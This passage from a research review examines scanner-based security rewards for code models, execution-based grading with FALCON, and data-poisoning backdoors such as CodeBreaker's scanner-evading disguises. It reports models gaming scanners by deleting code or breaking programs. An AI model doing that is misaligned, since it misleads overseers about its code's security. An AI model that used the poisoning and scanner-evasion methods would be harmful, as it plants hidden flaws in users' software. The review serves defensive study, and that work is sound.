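|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 21.0 → 25.8 | 19.0 → 18.1 | 28 → 29 of 119 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 26.5 → 29.5 | 30.4 → 34.3 | 39 → 50 of 119 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.0 → 37.3 | 32.9 → 34.3 | 40 → 46 of 119 |

The gains on executed tests are real for at least one model but mostly small, and CodeLlama's combined score fell. Wu and colleagues report a relative improvement of about 10% overall. For the larger Qwen model, this means the average combined score rose from 32.5 to 35.8. SecCoderX did avoid the large losses in functionality that SafeCoder and ProSec caused in the same tests.

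*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) also uses a language model in place of a scanner. This teacher model judges whether a program is vulnerable and picks out the pieces of text that make code secure, so training can reward those pieces directly.

### Use in released models

These are all research systems, and it is unclear whether AI companies use scanner rewards to train the models they release. A brief search of technical reports found no example, but it did not cover system cards, the documents on safety and capabilities that companies publish with new models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding reward based on tests and a model judge. The judge examines submissions that pass the tests, and those it classifies as successful cheating get zero reward. Its stated purpose is to catch cheating, which is different from finding vulnerabilities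 in honest code. Naik and colleagues write that production systems combine program execution, automated testing with unusual inputs, and expert review to assess security, but cite no source.

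## What independent security tests show about code optimized against a scanner

PurpCode's scores rose sharply on benchmarks that use a scanner but barely moved on the one that runs the code, which seems to have had only 25 tasks. Larger experiments now allow a firmer comparison. They take code optimized against a scanner, through training, prompting or repair, and check it with a method that wasn't used in the optimization. Code with a better scanner score is sometimes safer, but the real gain is often much smaller than the score suggests, and part of the apparent gain can come from programs that no longer work.

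### Clean reports on broken programs

*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) re-evaluated four published methods for making models write safer code. The version accepted at a 2026 software engineering conference is titled *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*. Earlier evaluations had usually measured security on one set of tasks and functionality on another, so a method could score well on security even if its programs did nothing useful. Dai, Xu and Tao ran both checks on the same programs, using 2,341 Python tasks and three scanners (CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer).

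Two of the methods, SVEN and SafeCoder, fine-tune a model on secure and vulnerable examples. CodeGuard+ changes how the model chooses each token, without retraining it. Only PromSec has a scanner in its loop. It runs the scanner, Bandit, on a program, revises the code, derives a new prompt from the revision, and repeats until Bandit reports no issues.

PromSec improved GPT-3.5-Turbo's scanner results on one set of 1,140 tasks. The share of programs that Bandit cleared rose from 75% to 85%, and the share that Bearer cleared rose from 64% to 73%. But the share that passed all their functional tests fell from 51% to 32%. The share that passed both those tests and all three scanners fell from 32% to 24%.

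Dai and colleagues inspected 183 cases in which a working program from the model DeepSeek-Coder was flagged at first, then passed the scanner but no longer worked. In 143 of them (78%), the method had simply removed the vulnerable code. Another eight contained junk, such as the word "task" over and over. In one example, the original program created files containing random numbers, as the task required, but didn't check the directory name it received. After CodeGuard+, only the import lines and the function's declaration remained.

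PromSec also broke 70% of DeepSeek-Coder's working programs that the scanners had already cleared, so deleting vulnerable lines does not explain all of the damage. The models in this study are old and mostly small, so current models may not show losses of the same size.

### Flaws in code that scanners clear

The combined scores above still rely on scanners for their security half. Dai and colleagues therefore also checked by hand a random sample of 44 programs from a model fine-tuned with SVEN. Their results cover 42 of these programs, and 21 were vulnerable. CodeQL missed 19 of the 21, Bandit missed 18 and Bearer missed 12. Two language models that judged the same programs flagged too many, with one labeling all 42 vulnerable and the other 38.

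CodeQL missed so many flaws that it cleared nearly 100% of programs on both sets of tasks, whether or not the model used one of the four methods. Its score would hardly have changed even if the code had become more secure.

Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a miss in *Position*, a critical review of research on secure code generation. A model trained with SVEN wrote a function that decodes a login token and passes it to `cPickle.loads`, a Python function that can run commands hidden in the data it reads. Bandit flagged the function, but CodeQL reported nothing because the error-handling block around the call broke its taint tracking. Tessa and colleagues also cite a result in which SVEN's score fell from 72% to 29% when programs had to pass functional tests as well as a scanner. They expect more scanners would lower the score further.

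Another way to test code that scanners have cleared is to attack it. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python files from three collections of security-related code. Neither scanner raised an alert on 654 of the files. A language model then listed 394 possible flaws in 235 of those 654 files, and an agent running the same model tried to exploit each flaw in five separate runs. A flaw counted as confirmed if at least three runs succeeded. The agent confirmed 120 flaws in 83 files, which is 12.7% of the 654.

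This is not a miss rate for ordinary code, because 106 of the 120 confirmed flaws came from RedCode, a collection of deliberately risky programs. In SecurityEval, a hand-curated set of coding tasks, the agent confirmed only 2 of 37 suspected flaws. Of the 120 confirmed flaws, 29 concerned weak random numbers, where an "exploit" may only show that the program uses an unsuitable generator. However, some of the 419 clean files in which the model flagged nothing may also be exploitable, because the agent never attacked them. Developers rarely test code this way because it is slow. The scanners took 77 seconds, while the two stages that used the language model took almost 29 hours.

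Nobody had optimized these files against Bandit or Semgrep, so the results show which vulnerabilities can remain in code that happens to raise no alerts. They don't show how the number of vulnerabilities changes once a model starts responding to a scanner's alerts.

### Giving a model the scanner's alerts

Lunghi and colleagues tested that change directly. In their main method, Steering, Semgrep checks the program each time the model finishes a line. If Semgrep raises an alert, the software deletes the code from the flagged line onward, adds the alert and a recommendation to the prompt, and lets the model continue. They compared Steering with several other strategies on three models and three benchmarks.

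The benchmark most favorable to scanners is RiskyPy, a set of 73 Python tasks chosen because scanners flag typical solutions to them. Lunghi and colleagues tested four scanner-guided strategies on three models and compared each of the 12 combinations with unguided code. In all 12, the share of programs that worked and had no alerts rose significantly, by 12 to 48 percentage points. When a language model that had played no part in the guidance judged security instead, the share of programs that worked and were judged secure rose significantly in only 2 of the 12 comparisons. In seven of the other ten, that share fell slightly, and in one it did not change, so a small sample hiding real gains does not fully explain the difference between the two measures.

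Both significant gains came from DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the most capable of the three models. The table also includes Self-Refine, in which the model criticizes and rewrites its own code without a scanner.

| Strategy | Works, no alerts | Works, judged secure | Works | Output tokens, relative to no guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 10.0% | 52.5% | 96.3% | 1 |
| Steering, with Semgrep | 57.1% | 64.4% | 82.2% | 1.7 |
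| FDSP, a repair loop with Bandit | 53.9% | 66.2% | 77.6% | 9.8 |
| Self-Refine, no scanner | 26.5% | 63.5% | 89.5% | 18.3 |

The rise from 52.5% to 64.4% is good evidence that scanner alerts can help a capable model write safer code, even after subtracting the programs that the guidance broke. But it is only about a quarter of the 47-point rise in the first column, and Self-Refine achieved nearly the same gain without a scanner. Semgrep's main advantage here was that it used less than a tenth of the tokens Self-Refine did.

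Lunghi and colleagues suggest that optimizing against scanners can make some vulnerabilities less visible without fixing them. False alarms must also account for part of the gap. Before any guidance, the judge rated 52.5% of the programs as working and secure, but only 10% worked and had no alerts. Many secure programs therefore had alerts, and rewriting them to remove the alerts improved the scanner score without making the programs safer. Depending on the model, 9% to 12% of the alerts that Steering acted on disappeared from programs that still worked but remained insecure. Some of those programs may have been insecure because of a different flaw, so the share of alerts that disappeared without the flaw being fixed could be lower.

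The judge is also imprecise. Two experienced engineers labeled 50 of the programs and agreed with each other on only 33. The judge's verdicts matched theirs on 28 of those 33. Its verdicts are therefore about as reliable as one engineer's, and differences of two or three points mean little.

Whether an alert helps depends heavily on the repair it calls for. One Semgrep rule asks the programmer to replace Python's standard XML parser with a safer one, which usually means changing a line or two. On two of the three models, steering resolved these alerts more often than it broke the program. Removing `eval` from a calculator program is harder, because the programmer has to write code that does its job. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash produced a secure, working program in 21 of 33 such cases and broke none, while Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 2 of 63 and broke 23. *Detect--Repair--Verify for LLM-Generated Code*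 (2026) found a similar pattern in repair loops that use tests to check each change, where repeated repair was more reliable within one file than across a whole project.

A scanner can't guide the repair of a flaw it doesn't report. On SecEvalPlus, a benchmark that runs security tests on the code, between 62% and 87% of each model's working programs failed at least one security test. Semgrep and Bandit together flagged at most 5.6% of those insecure programs. No strategy significantly improved results on this benchmark.

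BaxBench, which attacks running web applications, shows a different danger, that attack tests can be as misleading as a scanner if nobody also checks that the program works. As mentioned earlier, models on this benchmark removed a required network setting in 79 of 83 cases to satisfy a Semgrep rule. They typically bound the server to an address reachable only from inside its own container, so the functional tests failed, but so did the attacks. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's applications that worked fell from 66% to 48%, and the share that worked and resisted attack fell from 39% to 29%. The share that an attack could exploit also fell, from 32% to 22%, which on its own would look like an improvement in security.

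Researchers still report security gains as reductions in scanner alerts. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), for example, describes a repair pipeline that reduced static-analyzer findings by 42% in one version and 57% in another. Some of that reduction probably reflects a real drop in vulnerabilities, but we can't tell how much from a count of findings.

### How FALCON tests programs by running them

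FALCON, a system by Le and colleagues, instead attacks each program and grades what happens. A newly generated program comes with no security tests, and a language model that writes both the attack and the expected result can get either one wrong. FALCON therefore asks the model only for the attack.

First, a language model reads the task and the program and writes short attack scripts that call a chosen function with hostile inputs. The model must not state the expected result. For the lookup function described earlier, a script might pass a name containing an injection attempt and a distinctive marker, such as `MARK7' OR '1'='1`.

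Next, FALCON checks that each script is a fair test. A script might define its own `lookup` function by mistake and attack that instead, or open a secret file itself and then report a leak. Before the run, FALCON rejects any script that replaces the function under test or carries out the sensitive operation directly. After the run, it uses the record of function calls to confirm that the tested program caused the event. These checks rejected 11% of 24,515 scripts in one set of experiments.

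Running a script produces an execution trace, a record of inputs, outputs, errors and security-relevant events. The two versions of the lookup function would leave different traces:

```text
String formatting
  query:  SELECT email FROM users WHERE name = 'MARK7' OR '1'='1'

Parameterized
  query:  SELECT email FROM users WHERE name = %s
  value:  MARK7' OR '1'='1
```

In the last step, FALCON checks the trace for crashes caused by memory errors, then applies 21 hand-written detectors that cover 33 CWE types. The detector for SQL injection checks whether the attacker's text appears inside the query, as it does in the first trace. If no detector fires and the trace contains nothing suspicious, FALCON records no violation. A language model can judge the remaining traces, but it receives only the trace and the task description, not the code.

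This approach avoids a scanner weakness described in earlier sections. A function that assembles the name `execute` at run time may evade a taint tracker, but it sends the same query to the database and leaves the same evidence in the trace. Missing permission checks are still difficult to detect. FALCON looks for protected data that reaches a user whom the task describes as unauthorized, so the task must specify who should have access.

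Le and colleagues tested the judging step on attack inputs from CWEval with known correct verdicts. Crash checks and detectors alone were right 97.5% of the time. GPT-5.2 was right 88% of the time when it judged traces and 61% when it judged source code. CodeQL, which analyzed the code without running it, caught 34% of the violations and raised false alarms on 18% of the safe cases.

That comparison favors FALCON because the benchmark supplied the attacks. In actual use, FALCON's own attacker has to find an input that works. When GPT-5.4 attacked code it had also written, it exposed a violation in 20% of tasks with one script per task, 36% with a budget of 5 to 10 scripts, and 40% with 10 to 20. With a small budget, the attacker evidently misses flaws it would find with a larger one.

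### Repair with four kinds of feedback

Le and colleagues then compared FALCON with three other sources of feedback. GPT-5.4-mini wrote programs for the 119 CWEval tasks and revised them over five rounds, while CWEval's functional and security tests stayed hidden. The table's first results column shows the change in the share of programs that each source rated secure. The second shows the change in the functional-and-secure rate on the hidden tests.

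| Source of feedback | Change in its own score | Change on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| CodeQL | +5.0 points | +6.7 points |
| Language model that reads the code | +16.0 points | 0 |
| Language model that writes attacks and expected results | +11.8 points | −1.7 points |

With FALCON's feedback, the functional-and-secure rate rose from 61% to 87%. CodeQL's feedback helped less, and in this experiment CodeQL's results did not overstate the improvement. Its gain on the hidden tests was eight tasks, so the difference between CodeQL's two figures is too small to mean much. The most likely reason for the modest gain is that CodeQL reported few of the flaws. GPT-5.4-mini could repair the ones it reported, but the feedback did not identify the rest.

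The last row shows why FALCON doesn't ask its attacker for expected results. The scripts in that row also ran the code, but that wasn't enough to make their feedback useful, because the attacker had to predict what a secure program would return. When the prediction was wrong, a correct program failed the test and the coding model changed it unnecessarily.

FALCON's advantage shrinks on larger tasks. Le and colleagues also used it with coding agents on SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks in existing Python projects. Averaged over three agent programs, the share of GPT-5.4's patches that met the benchmark's security standard rose from 20% to 25%, and three other models gained between 3 and 5 points. About three quarters of the patches still failed after up to five rounds of attack and repair.

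### Training against a scanner and against executed attacks

A repair loop optimizes fairly weakly against a grader, because the model revises its code a few times at most. Reinforcement learning optimizes much more strongly. Le and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the 655 SecCodePLT+ tasks that Yao and colleagues had used for REAL. Functional tests supplied half of the reward in every run, and only the security half varied between runs.

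The researchers compared three graders: REAL's source-to-sink detector, FALCON, and SecCodePRM, a learned model that scores the security of code without running it. They also tried each pair, averaging the two scores. They trained each version three times with different random seeds, then measured the functional-and-secure rate on 164 new tasks, using the benchmark's own functional and safety tests.

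| Security half of the reward | Runs the code? | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL | No | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM | No | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | No | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | Yes | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and REAL | In part | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | In part | 52.0% | 77.3% |

Every policy's training reward rose steadily, so a developer watching only the reward would have thought all six runs were going well. But when the smaller model was trained with either REAL's reward or SecCodePRM, its functional-and-secure rate eventually fell while the reward kept rising. Researchers call this overoptimization, which means that a grader's score keeps improving while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or declines. These results are the clearest direct evidence so far that a scanner can become a worse guide to security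 the longer a model trains against it.

Some of the decline could be ordinary overfitting, since each policy went through the 655 tasks 50 times and the final tests used new tasks. But the FALCON policies trained on the same 655 tasks for as long and did better on the new ones, so repetition alone can't explain the difference between the rewards. The final score also combines function and security, so a fall could mean more vulnerable programs, more broken programs or both.

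The 7-billion-parameter results give less reason to doubt scanners. In Yao and colleagues' evaluation, 62% of their 7-billion-parameter model's programs on this benchmark worked and were clean according to their own detector. The figure for the retrained version was 57% in the executed tests. The two figures come from separate training runs, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that most of REAL's apparent success at that size was genuine. Le and colleagues did not train a version on functional tests alone, so their experiment does not show how much REAL's detector helped compared with no security reward.

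### Why combining graders sometimes helps

The rewards for individual programs show what a second security grader can add. Suppose each program passes all its functional tests, and its security score is the average of the two graders' scores.

| Working program | REAL only | FALCON only | REAL and FALCON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure, no alert from either | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Secure, falsely flagged by REAL | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
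| Flawed, only REAL detects it | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Flawed, only FALCON detects it | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Flawed, both detect it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Flawed, neither detects it | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each grader alone gives full reward to some flawed programs that the other would catch. Combining them penalizes all of those programs and halves the penalty from REAL's false alarms. Code with a flaw that both graders miss still earns the same reward as secure code, as in the earlier calculation for a single scanner.

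At both model sizes, REAL and SecCodePRM together scored slightly lower than REAL alone, although by this reasoning they should have helped each other. Both graders judge code without running it, so they may miss many of the same flaws. Or SecCodePRM may have been the weaker grader and diluted REAL's score. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. SecCodePRM was not useless, though, since combining it with FALCON gave the best result of all for the larger model.

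Despite these results, analyzing code can give a better reward than running it. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* compared the two on ordinary programming benchmarks and found that rewarding code for passing a static checker worked better than rewarding it for passing executed tests on three of four models. Those benchmarks measure whether programs work, not whether they are secure. Still, a static checker can provide a useful reward when the problems it flags match what the final test measures.

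### What FALCON can still miss

FALCON reports that a program is secure when at least one fair attack ran and none exposed a violation, but the program may still have a flaw that appears only with an input the attacker never tried. The detectors, which Le and colleagues wrote by hand from CWE descriptions, also have gaps. During training, they left out the language model that judges unresolved traces because they wanted to base every penalty on a definite event. False alarms, they reasoned, would push the policy toward overcautious code that works less well. As a result, unresolved traces earn a full security score, as do programs on which no attack script ran properly.

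Training also reused the same attacks throughout. To save time, Le and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-8B, write one set of scripts for each task before training, based on the untrained model's solutions. A policy could learn to resist only those scripts. For example, if every script for a file-reading task used `../` to try to leave the permitted folder, a program that blocked `../` but accepted a full path such as `/etc/passwd` would get full reward. The good results on held-out tests suggest that any such overfitting did not cancel the benefit in these runs. A longer run would give the policy more time to find such gaps. Le and colleagues propose writing new scripts periodically during training, but have not yet tested how often this would be needed.

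## Poisoning experiments designed around scanners

Since 2020, several research groups have made code models suggest vulnerable code by planting examples in the models' training data. The early attacks left flaws that a scanner could find, either in the planted files or in the trained model's suggestions. CodeBreaker, an attack published in 2024, used a language model to write vulnerable code that scanners missed in both places.

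### Plain payloads and payloads hidden in comments

Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, attacked two models that completed lines of code, one of them based on GPT-2. They poisoned the models with ordinary program files in which one security choice was wrong, such as a weak encryption mode. In the strongest version, the attacker fine-tuned the model directly on these files, and the chance that the GPT-2 model's top suggestion was the weak mode rose from 0% to 100%. A targeted version raised that chance to 73% in one chosen project, while the model almost never suggested the weak mode elsewhere.

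A weaker attacker, who can only add files to public projects, needs a way to get those files into a training set. Developers often select training code by popularity, and Schuster and colleagues note that about 600 stars on GitHub put a project among the top 5,000 in Python. Anyone can inflate a project's star count with fake accounts. The planted files had to be valid Python, but they didn't have to work, because nobody runs the files in a training set.

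The payload was in plain view, however. Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *TrojanPuzzle*, repeated the attack with a flaw in how a program builds web pages, and an existing Semgrep rule found every poisoned file. They then designed two attacks to avoid detection. COVERT puts the vulnerable code in comments and docstrings, the descriptive text inside a program, which scanners generally ignore but models learn from. TrojanPuzzle also leaves out a suspicious part of the payload, so a defender can't find it by searching for that text. The model learns from many varied copies to fill the gap with a word from the user's prompt.

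Aghakhani and colleagues tested the attacks on four vulnerabilities with a 350-million-parameter model, poisoning 0.2% of its fine-tuning files. They generated ten completions for each prompt and counted an attack as successful if at least one was insecure. The plain attack succeeded on 42% of prompts. COVERT, which hides the whole payload in comments, succeeded on 41%, and TrojanPuzzle, which also leaves out part of the payload, succeeded on 20%.

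*An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out a weakness in both attacks. The finished model writes the flaw as ordinary code, so a scanner that ignored the planted comment can still flag the model's suggestion. A developer can also remove the poison by deleting comments before fine-tuning. If reinforcement learning followed, a scanner in the reward could penalize the flaw whenever the model wrote it.

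### CodeBreaker's search for disguises

Yan and colleagues' CodeBreaker attack puts the payload back into working code and disguises it. The model learns the disguised form and reproduces it, so the same disguise hides the payload from scanners in both the training file and the model's suggestions.

The search starts from code that scanners flag. GPT-4 proposes a rewrite, and three scanners (Semgrep, Bandit and Snyk Code) check it. The program keeps the rewrites that evade the most scanners with the smallest changes and uses them as starting points for the next round. A rewrite succeeds when none of the three scanners reports the original flaw. Yan and colleagues ran this search on 15 types of vulnerability in Python and collected 50 successful rewrites for each type. Finding ten successful rewrites took about three or four rounds on average.

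The language model, GPT-4, made a large difference. The researchers replaced it with 20 standard code transformations, chosen at random, and ran the search on three of the vulnerabilities. For one vulnerability, 2 of 102 results evaded all five scanners, and for the other two, none did. GPT-4 could choose a change that suited the flaw and apply it only where needed.

But GPT-4 had help devising the disguises. Yan and colleagues had studied how Semgrep detects 247 vulnerabilities and used what they learned to write worked examples for the prompt. The attack therefore relied on expert knowledge of a public scanner's rules, although the attacker supposedly doesn't know which scanners the victim uses.

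The search also did not test whether the flaw survived each rewrite. It relied on instructing GPT-4 to preserve the code's behavior. Some of the 750 successful rewrites may therefore have evaded the scanners because GPT-4 had accidentally fixed the flaw, which would make the pass rates below too high.

### Results from the two scanners outside the search

Every successful rewrite passed Semgrep, Bandit and Snyk Code, because the search discarded any that didn't. Those 100% pass rates don't measure how well a disguise works against a scanner that the attacker hasn't tried. They also overstate how many scanners the rewrites had to evade, because Bandit had no rule for 5 of the 15 vulnerabilities and Snyk Code had none for 3. Neither had a rule for one of the vulnerabilities, so Semgrep was the only effective scanner in the search for that one.

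The useful figures come from CodeQL and SonarCloud, which the researchers ran only on the finished rewrites. On average, 94% of the rewrites passed CodeQL, with rates ranging from 62% to 100% depending on the vulnerability type. For 8 of the 15 types, all 50 rewrites passed. SonarCloud had rules for 13 of the types, and between 94% and 100% of the rewrites for each of those types passed it.

Code selected to evade some scanners also seems more likely to evade another, which suggests that the scanners' misses are not independent. For three of the vulnerabilities, Yan and colleagues tested GPT-4's rewrites against CodeQL. Among rewrites that had already evaded the first three scanners, 92%, 98% and 100% passed. In separate runs that counted all rewrites, including those that one of the first three scanners caught, 62%, 79% and 100% passed. The comparison is rough because the runs differed.

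Whether the disguised code also evaded CodeQL depended heavily on the prompt. For the web-page flaw, the researchers compared four prompts, made from two worked examples and two sets of instructions. All the rewrites evaded the three scanners used in the search, but the share that also evaded CodeQL was 26%, 54%, 92% or 96%, depending on the prompt. The researchers chose the prompt that gave 92% because its rewrites stayed closer to the original code. CodeQL's results therefore helped shape the attack on this flaw, so CodeQL was not a fully independent check.

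The 26% result is encouraging for defenders because CodeQL caught about three quarters of the disguises from an attacker who had beaten three other scanners but had used a less suitable example. Even a 94% pass rate leaves some risk for an attacker who plants many different disguises. If each of 20 disguises had an independent 94% chance of passing CodeQL, the chance of it flagging at least one would be 1 − 0.94²⁰, or about 71%.

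CodeBreaker avoids that risk by repeating a single disguise. For each poisoning experiment, Yan and colleagues chose a payload that had passed all five scanners, so these experiments assume an attacker who can check all five in advance. The pass rates for CodeQL and SonarCloud, by contrast, measure how well disguises transfer to other scanners.

The researchers also scanned disguised versions of 30 vulnerabilities with the full security rule sets of all five tools, to check whether the disguises might trigger other rules. They found no new alerts. In a second stage, they disguised payloads further to evade language models used as detectors. Newer models have changed this defense considerably.

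### What the poisoned models wrote

For the main poisoning experiments, Yan and colleagues fine-tuned CodeGen-Multi, a model with 350 million parameters, on 80,000 Python files. The attacker supplied 160 of these files (0.2%), of which 140 contained the payload (seven copies each of 20 files) and 20 were secure examples without the trigger.

The experiment covered only 3 of the 15 vulnerabilities. The first inserts visitors' input into a web page without making it safe, which can allow cross-site scripting. The second turns off the check that a program is talking to the right server. The third makes a server accept connections from every network, including ones its owner meant to exclude.

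They then gave the model 40 unfinished programs, with and without the trigger, and asked for ten completions of each. The next table compares CodeBreaker with the older attacks when the trigger was a comment. It shows the share of the 400 completions that contained a working payload, averaged over three rounds of fine-tuning.

| Attack | Unsafe web page | No server check | Open to all networks |
|---|---|---|---|
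| Plain payload | 39% | 39% | 44% |
| COVERT | 7% | 34% | 35% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 8% | 40% | 2% |
| CodeBreaker | 37% | 35% | 44% |

CodeBreaker's rates are within five points of the plain attack's on all three flaws, so the disguise did little to reduce the attack's success. Yan and colleagues report that scanners or GPT-4 could detect all the vulnerable completions from the other three attacks, but none of CodeBreaker's. The rates are somewhat favorable to every attack, because the researchers tried three settings for the randomness of the model's output and reported the highest result.

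The model generally reproduced the disguise intact. The researchers read its completions for the first two flaws and found that about 97% and 96% of those containing parts of the payload were fully functional.

A comment is a convenient trigger in an experiment, but the attacker has to get it into the victim's program, so Yan and colleagues also tried two triggers made of code. One imported an unrelated library. The other was an import that programs of the relevant kind normally contain, so a programmer would activate it without further action by the attacker. Each cell below gives CodeBreaker's rate with the trigger, then without it.

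| Flaw | Comment | Unrelated import | Common import |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe web page | 37% / 0.2% | 38% / 10% | 34% / 5% |
| No server check | 35% / 0.2% | 32% / 0.4% | 5% / 2% |
| Open to all networks | 44% / 23% | 62% / 19% | 43% / 36% |

For the first two flaws, the comment almost perfectly controlled whether the model wrote the payload. For the third, the model often wrote the payload without the comment, so a developer who used something other than a scanner to check the code it produced from ordinary prompts would probably have noticed the flaw.

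The common import also had little effect on the second flaw, at 5%. Yan and colleagues estimate that the fine-tuning set contained over 700 clean files with the same import, which they say taught the model the secure behavior and diluted the effect of the 160 poisoned files. Popular libraries may therefore be harder to attack with so few poisoned files.

Standard quality checks did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned models predicted ordinary code about as well as a model fine-tuned on clean files, and those poisoned with the web-page flaw also did as well on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

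An attacker can plant several disguises in case a defender learns one and searches for it. In one experiment, the researchers divided 420 vulnerable files equally among three disguises of the web-page flaw. At the most random output setting, the model wrote the three disguises 59, 43 and 17 times in 400 completions. Filtering out the one it wrote most often before training would have left the other two in the training data.

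### Whether programmers noticed

Yan and colleagues also watched ten programmers use a poisoned model in a code editor. The programmers averaged 5.7 years of programming experience, and six had security experience. All ten knew they were testing a coding assistant, but not that it would suggest vulnerable code.

Their task was to fetch a list of products and display it on a web page, and the model offered payloads for two of the flaws above. All ten finished with vulnerable code. Nine accepted at least one payload unchanged. The tenth, who had security experience, doubted whether the suggestion worked and edited it, but left the flaw in.

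Each participant then wrote a chat server with the help of a clean model. The researchers found no significant difference in how often participants accepted suggestions from the two models. However, the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves, because a test with ten participants could have detected only a very large difference, and everyone used the poisoned model first and on a different task.

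These programmers did not catch the flaws, but the study doesn't show that the disguise was the reason, because no group received the same flaws in plain form. The disguise is essential for getting past a scanner, but programmers who weren't looking for security problems might have accepted the plain flaws just as readily.

### Larger models and other kinds of poison

A model with 350 million parameters was small even in 2024. Yan and colleagues repeated the web-page flaw attack on a version with 2.7 billion parameters. After three rounds of fine-tuning, 20.5% of the larger model's completions contained the disguised payload, compared with 31% for the small model. But the larger model wrote at least one vulnerable completion for 20 of the 40 prompts, compared with 18 for the small one. It's hard to see a clear effect of size in these numbers.

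The amount of clean data mattered more. When the researchers doubled the fine-tuning set to 160,000 files without adding poisoned ones, the average success rate for two of their disguises fell from 33% to 16% by the end of training. A third, more elaborate disguise succeeded as often as before.

In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) later rebuilt all four attacks on models closer to current ones to test a detector. They poisoned 84 models of about 7 billion parameters, from three model families, and six models of 14 to 34 billion. They poisoned 1% to 5% of the fine-tuning data, 5 to 25 times the 0.2% used in the original CodeBreaker experiments, so their results don't show that 0.2% would be enough to poison these models.

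Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *Poison with Style*, poisoned the largest models in this line of work, with 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters. Their attack differs in using the formatting style of the user's code as the trigger. On one type of flaw, the 32-billion-parameter model wrote vulnerable code in 95% of cases when the style matched. In this scenario, the attacker fine-tunes an entire model and publishes it as secure, which allows far more poison, between about 13,600 and 32,700 training samples for each type of weakness.

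Tran and colleagues used CodeQL to confirm that their generated examples were vulnerable, and did not search for code that evades scanners, so a defender with CodeQL should be able to find many of the examples. But the researchers report that the attack still worked when a different static analyzer checked the poisoned model's output. Whether an attacker needs to disguise the vulnerable code may therefore depend on which scanner the victim uses.

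CodeBreaker's results are also limited to Python and to scanners as they were in 2024, so the pass rates above don't measure how many of the disguises would evade current rules. All of these attacks use supervised fine-tuning, whereas in reinforcement learning a grader could in principle discourage the payload.

### A planted habit that reinforcement learning made stronger

Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) showed in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* that reinforcement learning with clean prompts and an honest reward can strengthen a behavior that an attacker planted earlier.

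In one experiment, an attacker added a small number of poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data of Qwen3-8B, teaching the model to consult an outside server the attacker controlled. The habit was too weak to notice after fine-tuning. But the server supplied correct answers, so during reinforcement learning the responses that used it earned more reward than the model's own attempts, and training made them more common. The attacker never touched the prompts, the reward or the training software.

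The server sent each correct answer with a short coding example containing a flaw that lets an outsider run commands on the computer. The model copied the example into its response, and training reinforced the whole response. Lai and colleagues then gave the model 300 new coding prompts and counted only responses written without the server's help. The table shows how often these responses contained the flaw.

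| Poisoned fine-tuning examples | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 80 | 4% | 26% |
| 100 | 6% | 52% |
| 300 | 6% | 72% |

The unpoisoned control is strong evidence that the attack, not reinforcement learning in general, caused the increase. The effect was smaller on Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, where the rate rose by about ten points to between 18% and 22%, but the researchers also used fewer poisoned examples there (30 to 50).

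The vulnerable code earned no reward itself, but it became more common because it appeared in the same responses as correct answers and the reward did not penalize it. In scanner-graded training, a disguised vulnerability would also go unpenalized, so it could become more common in much the same way.

But the experiment did not test that case. The payload was plain, and Lai and colleagues identified it by matching a simple pattern, which a scanner could also do. Scanning every response during training could have kept the payload from being rewarded along with the rest of the response. The attack also works only if the training environment allows connections to the attacker's server throughout the run, so blocking outside connections would stop it.

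Another version of the attack, in which the server requested a product recommendation instead of vulnerable code, failed on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The model learned to consult the server, doing so on about 73% of held-out prompts containing the trigger, but it refused to copy what it took to be advertising. Lai and colleagues report no test with vulnerable code on this model and caution that it might not refuse payloads its safety training doesn't cover.

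### The combination that remains untested

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that plants disguised vulnerabilities in a model and then trains it with a reward based on scanner findings. A search of recent papers found none, although it was not exhaustive. CodeBreaker disguises vulnerabilities but does not use reinforcement learning, and the study of amplified backdoors uses reinforcement learning but neither disguises nor a scanner. Le and colleagues and *SecureCodeRL* used scanner findings in the reward but did not study poisoning.

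The idealized calculation for equal rewards gives a rough estimate. Suppose that on prompts with the trigger, a poisoned model writes the disguised flaw 37% of the time, as CodeBreaker's did for the web-page flaw, plain flaws 20% of the time, and secure code 43% of the time. If training removes the plain flaws and leaves the ratio of the other two unchanged, the disguised flaw rises to 37/80, or 46%. If the payload were plain instead of disguised, the same training would remove nearly all the flaws.

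That calculation assumes that the trigger appears in the training prompts. If it never does, the policy may never write the payload during training, and the scanner has no payload to flag. Even a plain payload that the scanner would have flagged could then survive. Lai and colleagues chose trigger phrases that are common in public training sets partly because reinforcement learning could strengthen the behavior only if the trigger appeared in training.

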